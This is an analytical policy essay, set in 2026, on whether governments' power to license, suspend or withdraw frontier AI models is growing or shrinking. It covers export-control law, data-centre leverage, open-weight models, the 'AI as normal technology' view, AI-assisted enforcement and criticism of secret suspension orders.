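
China has licensed AI for longer, and under published rules. Every public-facing generative AI service there must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

Licensing reaches only companies within a state's jurisdiction, and works best on those that keep their weights private. China's rules haven't stopped Z.ai and Moonshot from releasing open-weight models. The US government would find it hard to close this gap at home. Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews will be ineffective unless governments also ban open-weight models that fail them. But *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings have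 left the federal government little room to regulate such models. Commercial opposition is also strong. In July, more than 100 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang urging the government not to restrict open weights, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026).

The government's power has an uncertain legal basis even over American companies. The government did not publish its June letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cites a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. Export rules cover the "release" of a technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside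 these rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal theory plausible, but notes that in January the House thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. If a developer sued, a court could take away much of the power Washington acquired in June.

The government may also lack the staff to use its power over AI well. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a leading role in the new testing and would write the rules under the AI Kill Switch Act. It had lost a third of its staff by June, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

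### Larger sites and larger investments

An AI company could not easily move a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, whereas Bitcoin miners shipped their machines abroad when China banned mining. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Each new site needs land, permits and a grid connection, so even local officials have some leverage. New York's legislature passed a statewide data-centre moratorium in June, and Illinois and Ohio have paused tax incentives.

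Companies that raise this much money also have more to lose by defying a government. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) would put similar pressure on other states by refusing advanced chips to any country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI.

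This argument is strong for the companies at the frontier but much weaker for everyone else, because smaller owners can hold a falling share of the world's chips and still have more chips each year. Huge investments also make a halt look more costly, and Graylin and Rosenwasser already consider the spending a threat to American economic stability.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, questions whether governments could lose control over AI at a single moment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much economic effect. They also think control takes many forms. Even if no government could withdraw a model, an organisation using it, such as a hospital, could still audit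 and monitor it, install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong, and give it access only to what it needs for its task.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written shortly before the June executive order, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on efforts to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best private ones by a few months at most. To maintain that gap, a government would have to license releases, restrict open weights and keep tightening the rules as capabilities advanced. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

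They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means paying experts to find flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power companies to fix them. For biological attacks, it means checking orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of cyber defence.

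The essays' case that government power to halt AI is growing is weaker than their case that this power matters less than people think. On open-weight models, Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree with Barnett that governments cannot hold capabilities back for long. Only their argument about slow adoption favours lasting state power. If firms take many years to build their work around AI, governments will remain willing to switch it off for longer.

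But slow adoption does not slow the copying of weights. A hospital may need years to adopt a model that a criminal can download in an afternoon, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt. In the blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, and denies that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. Resilience also takes time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on it underwhelming. They accept that a short review before release could help if defenders used the time. That seems the most useful way to combine the two approaches, since a delay of a few months achieves little unless vulnerabilities are patched.

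### AI as a tool of enforcement

States can also use AI to strengthen their own surveillance and policing. In an interview with Mounk, the policy analyst Dean Ball explains that American officials generally need a warrant to wiretap someone but can often acquire data about people in other ways. Staff have never had time to read most of this data, but AI models can read it. Nonzero gives the example of a president who uses a powerful model to search public data about political enemies for patterns that a weaker system would miss.

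The same ability could help governments restrain AI. Inspectors looking for hidden chips have to compare customs declarations, electricity bills and sales records, and a model could do this tedious work for every warehouse in a country. A government that reviews models before release may also have better models than the people it is looking for, as the federal agencies that had Mythos 5 briefly did in late June.

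However, closer surveillance does not necessarily give a government more control over copied weights, because a file on a disconnected drive leaves few records for even an excellent model to find. Police and tax officials who rely on AI would also find it harder to give up, as the Pentagon found with Claude. AI enforcement would therefore help a state find hidden hardware but make the state less willing to switch AI off everywhere. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve certain high-risk government uses in advance, which might limit this dependence as well as abuse.

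### Objections to secret orders

Many critics of the June order worry that governments have too much power over AI. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that people should be able to know the rules in advance and follow them, and that officials should act only with clear authority and treat like cases alike. He thinks the order failed these tests because Anthropic announced it before the government did, hardly anyone had expected it, and other companies sold models with advanced cyber capabilities.

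The order's critics also suspect a political motive. Rozenshtein reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. The delay of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason for the order. But OpenAI waited only 12 days for permission to launch widely, while Anthropic lost a product already on sale.

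The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August, but only the participating companies know the details, according to The Morning Dispatch. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back a company because the president's family has invested in its competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had. Large developers may like the arrangement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that it lets them keep smaller rivals out and depends on their cooperation.

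Few of these critics oppose all government power to block a model. The Center for American Progress would let Congress authorise temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Nonzero found the suspension of Fable 5 defensible because the model might have helped someone make a biological weapon, but wants Congress to limit the power. Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical, and fear that emergency controls would permanently expand the government's authority over what people may publish.

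### Are users moving to models that nobody can withdraw?

Abusing this power could shorten the time governments have it, as well as harm the targeted companies. A foreign bank that loses its AI model overnight has reason to download an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. As more customers do this, developers of open-weight models gain money and users, and the companies that obey American orders account for less of the world's AI. The government may then have power over fewer systems in a real emergency.

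Competitors saw the order as an opportunity. The day after it, Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and promoted it as available without borders, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Japanese company Sakana advertised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own systems. But Z.ai could not have trained a model with 744 billion weights in a day, so the order cannot be why it built GLM-5.2, though it can explain the marketing and perhaps the timing of the release.

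Data on use is also ambiguous. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026 on OpenRouter, an American marketplace where developers access hundreds of models. By mid-July the five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But the top four were already Chinese in the week of the order, which arrived on a Friday evening, according to Fortune (2026). Price is probably the main reason. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a start-up that cut its running costs by 90 per cent when it switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek.

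OpenRouter's figures also exaggerate the shift, because they measure words processed instead of money spent and leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Spending data from the payments company Ramp shows a much smaller change. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers paying for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, while Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. The US government could also order an American platform to drop a model, and customers could avoid such an order only by running the model's weights themselves or using a foreign host.

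Other governments are looking for alternatives too. Lawfare reports that Malaysia and similar countries describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the cut-off will encourage such efforts. It describes a British industry plan for a sovereign frontier model and an EU package on technological independence. Both were announced around the time of the order, so the order is very unlikely to have caused them. They would also have a different effect from open weights. A model hosted in Britain would give British ministers power over a frontier system, which they now lack, but a worldwide halt would then need the agreement of one more country.

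So far there is good evidence of a shift towards open-weight models, but little evidence that the June order caused it. A better test would compare foreign and American customers before and after a suspension, because foreign customers have more reason to fear another.

### Where the two sides disagree

People who think state power over AI is growing mostly have hosted models and large data centres in mind, while those who think it is shrinking are more concerned with copied weights and small clusters. Both groups can be right about the cases they focus on, but they disagree on several predictions that researchers could check.

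| Question | Evidence that state power is growing | Evidence that it is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Can Washington stop a developer that resists? | A court upholds an order that the developer has challenged | A court rules that using a hosted model is not an export, and Congress does not act |
| Can licensing hold back a capability? | A regulator persuades a developer not to publish dangerous weights | An open-weight model matches one that a government is still blocking |
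| Does concentration make chips easier to control? | Audits find fewer missing chips each year | The number of missing chips rises, even if their share falls |
| Does slow adoption give society time? | Hospitals and utilities fix flaws before attackers use new models against them | Attackers do serious damage with a model that few organisations have adopted |
| Do secret orders drive users away? | Foreign customers stay after another suspension | They leave faster than American customers |

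On the second question, one result already supports the pessimists, though only on a narrow task. Kimi K2.7 could find the software flaws behind the Fable 5 suspension.
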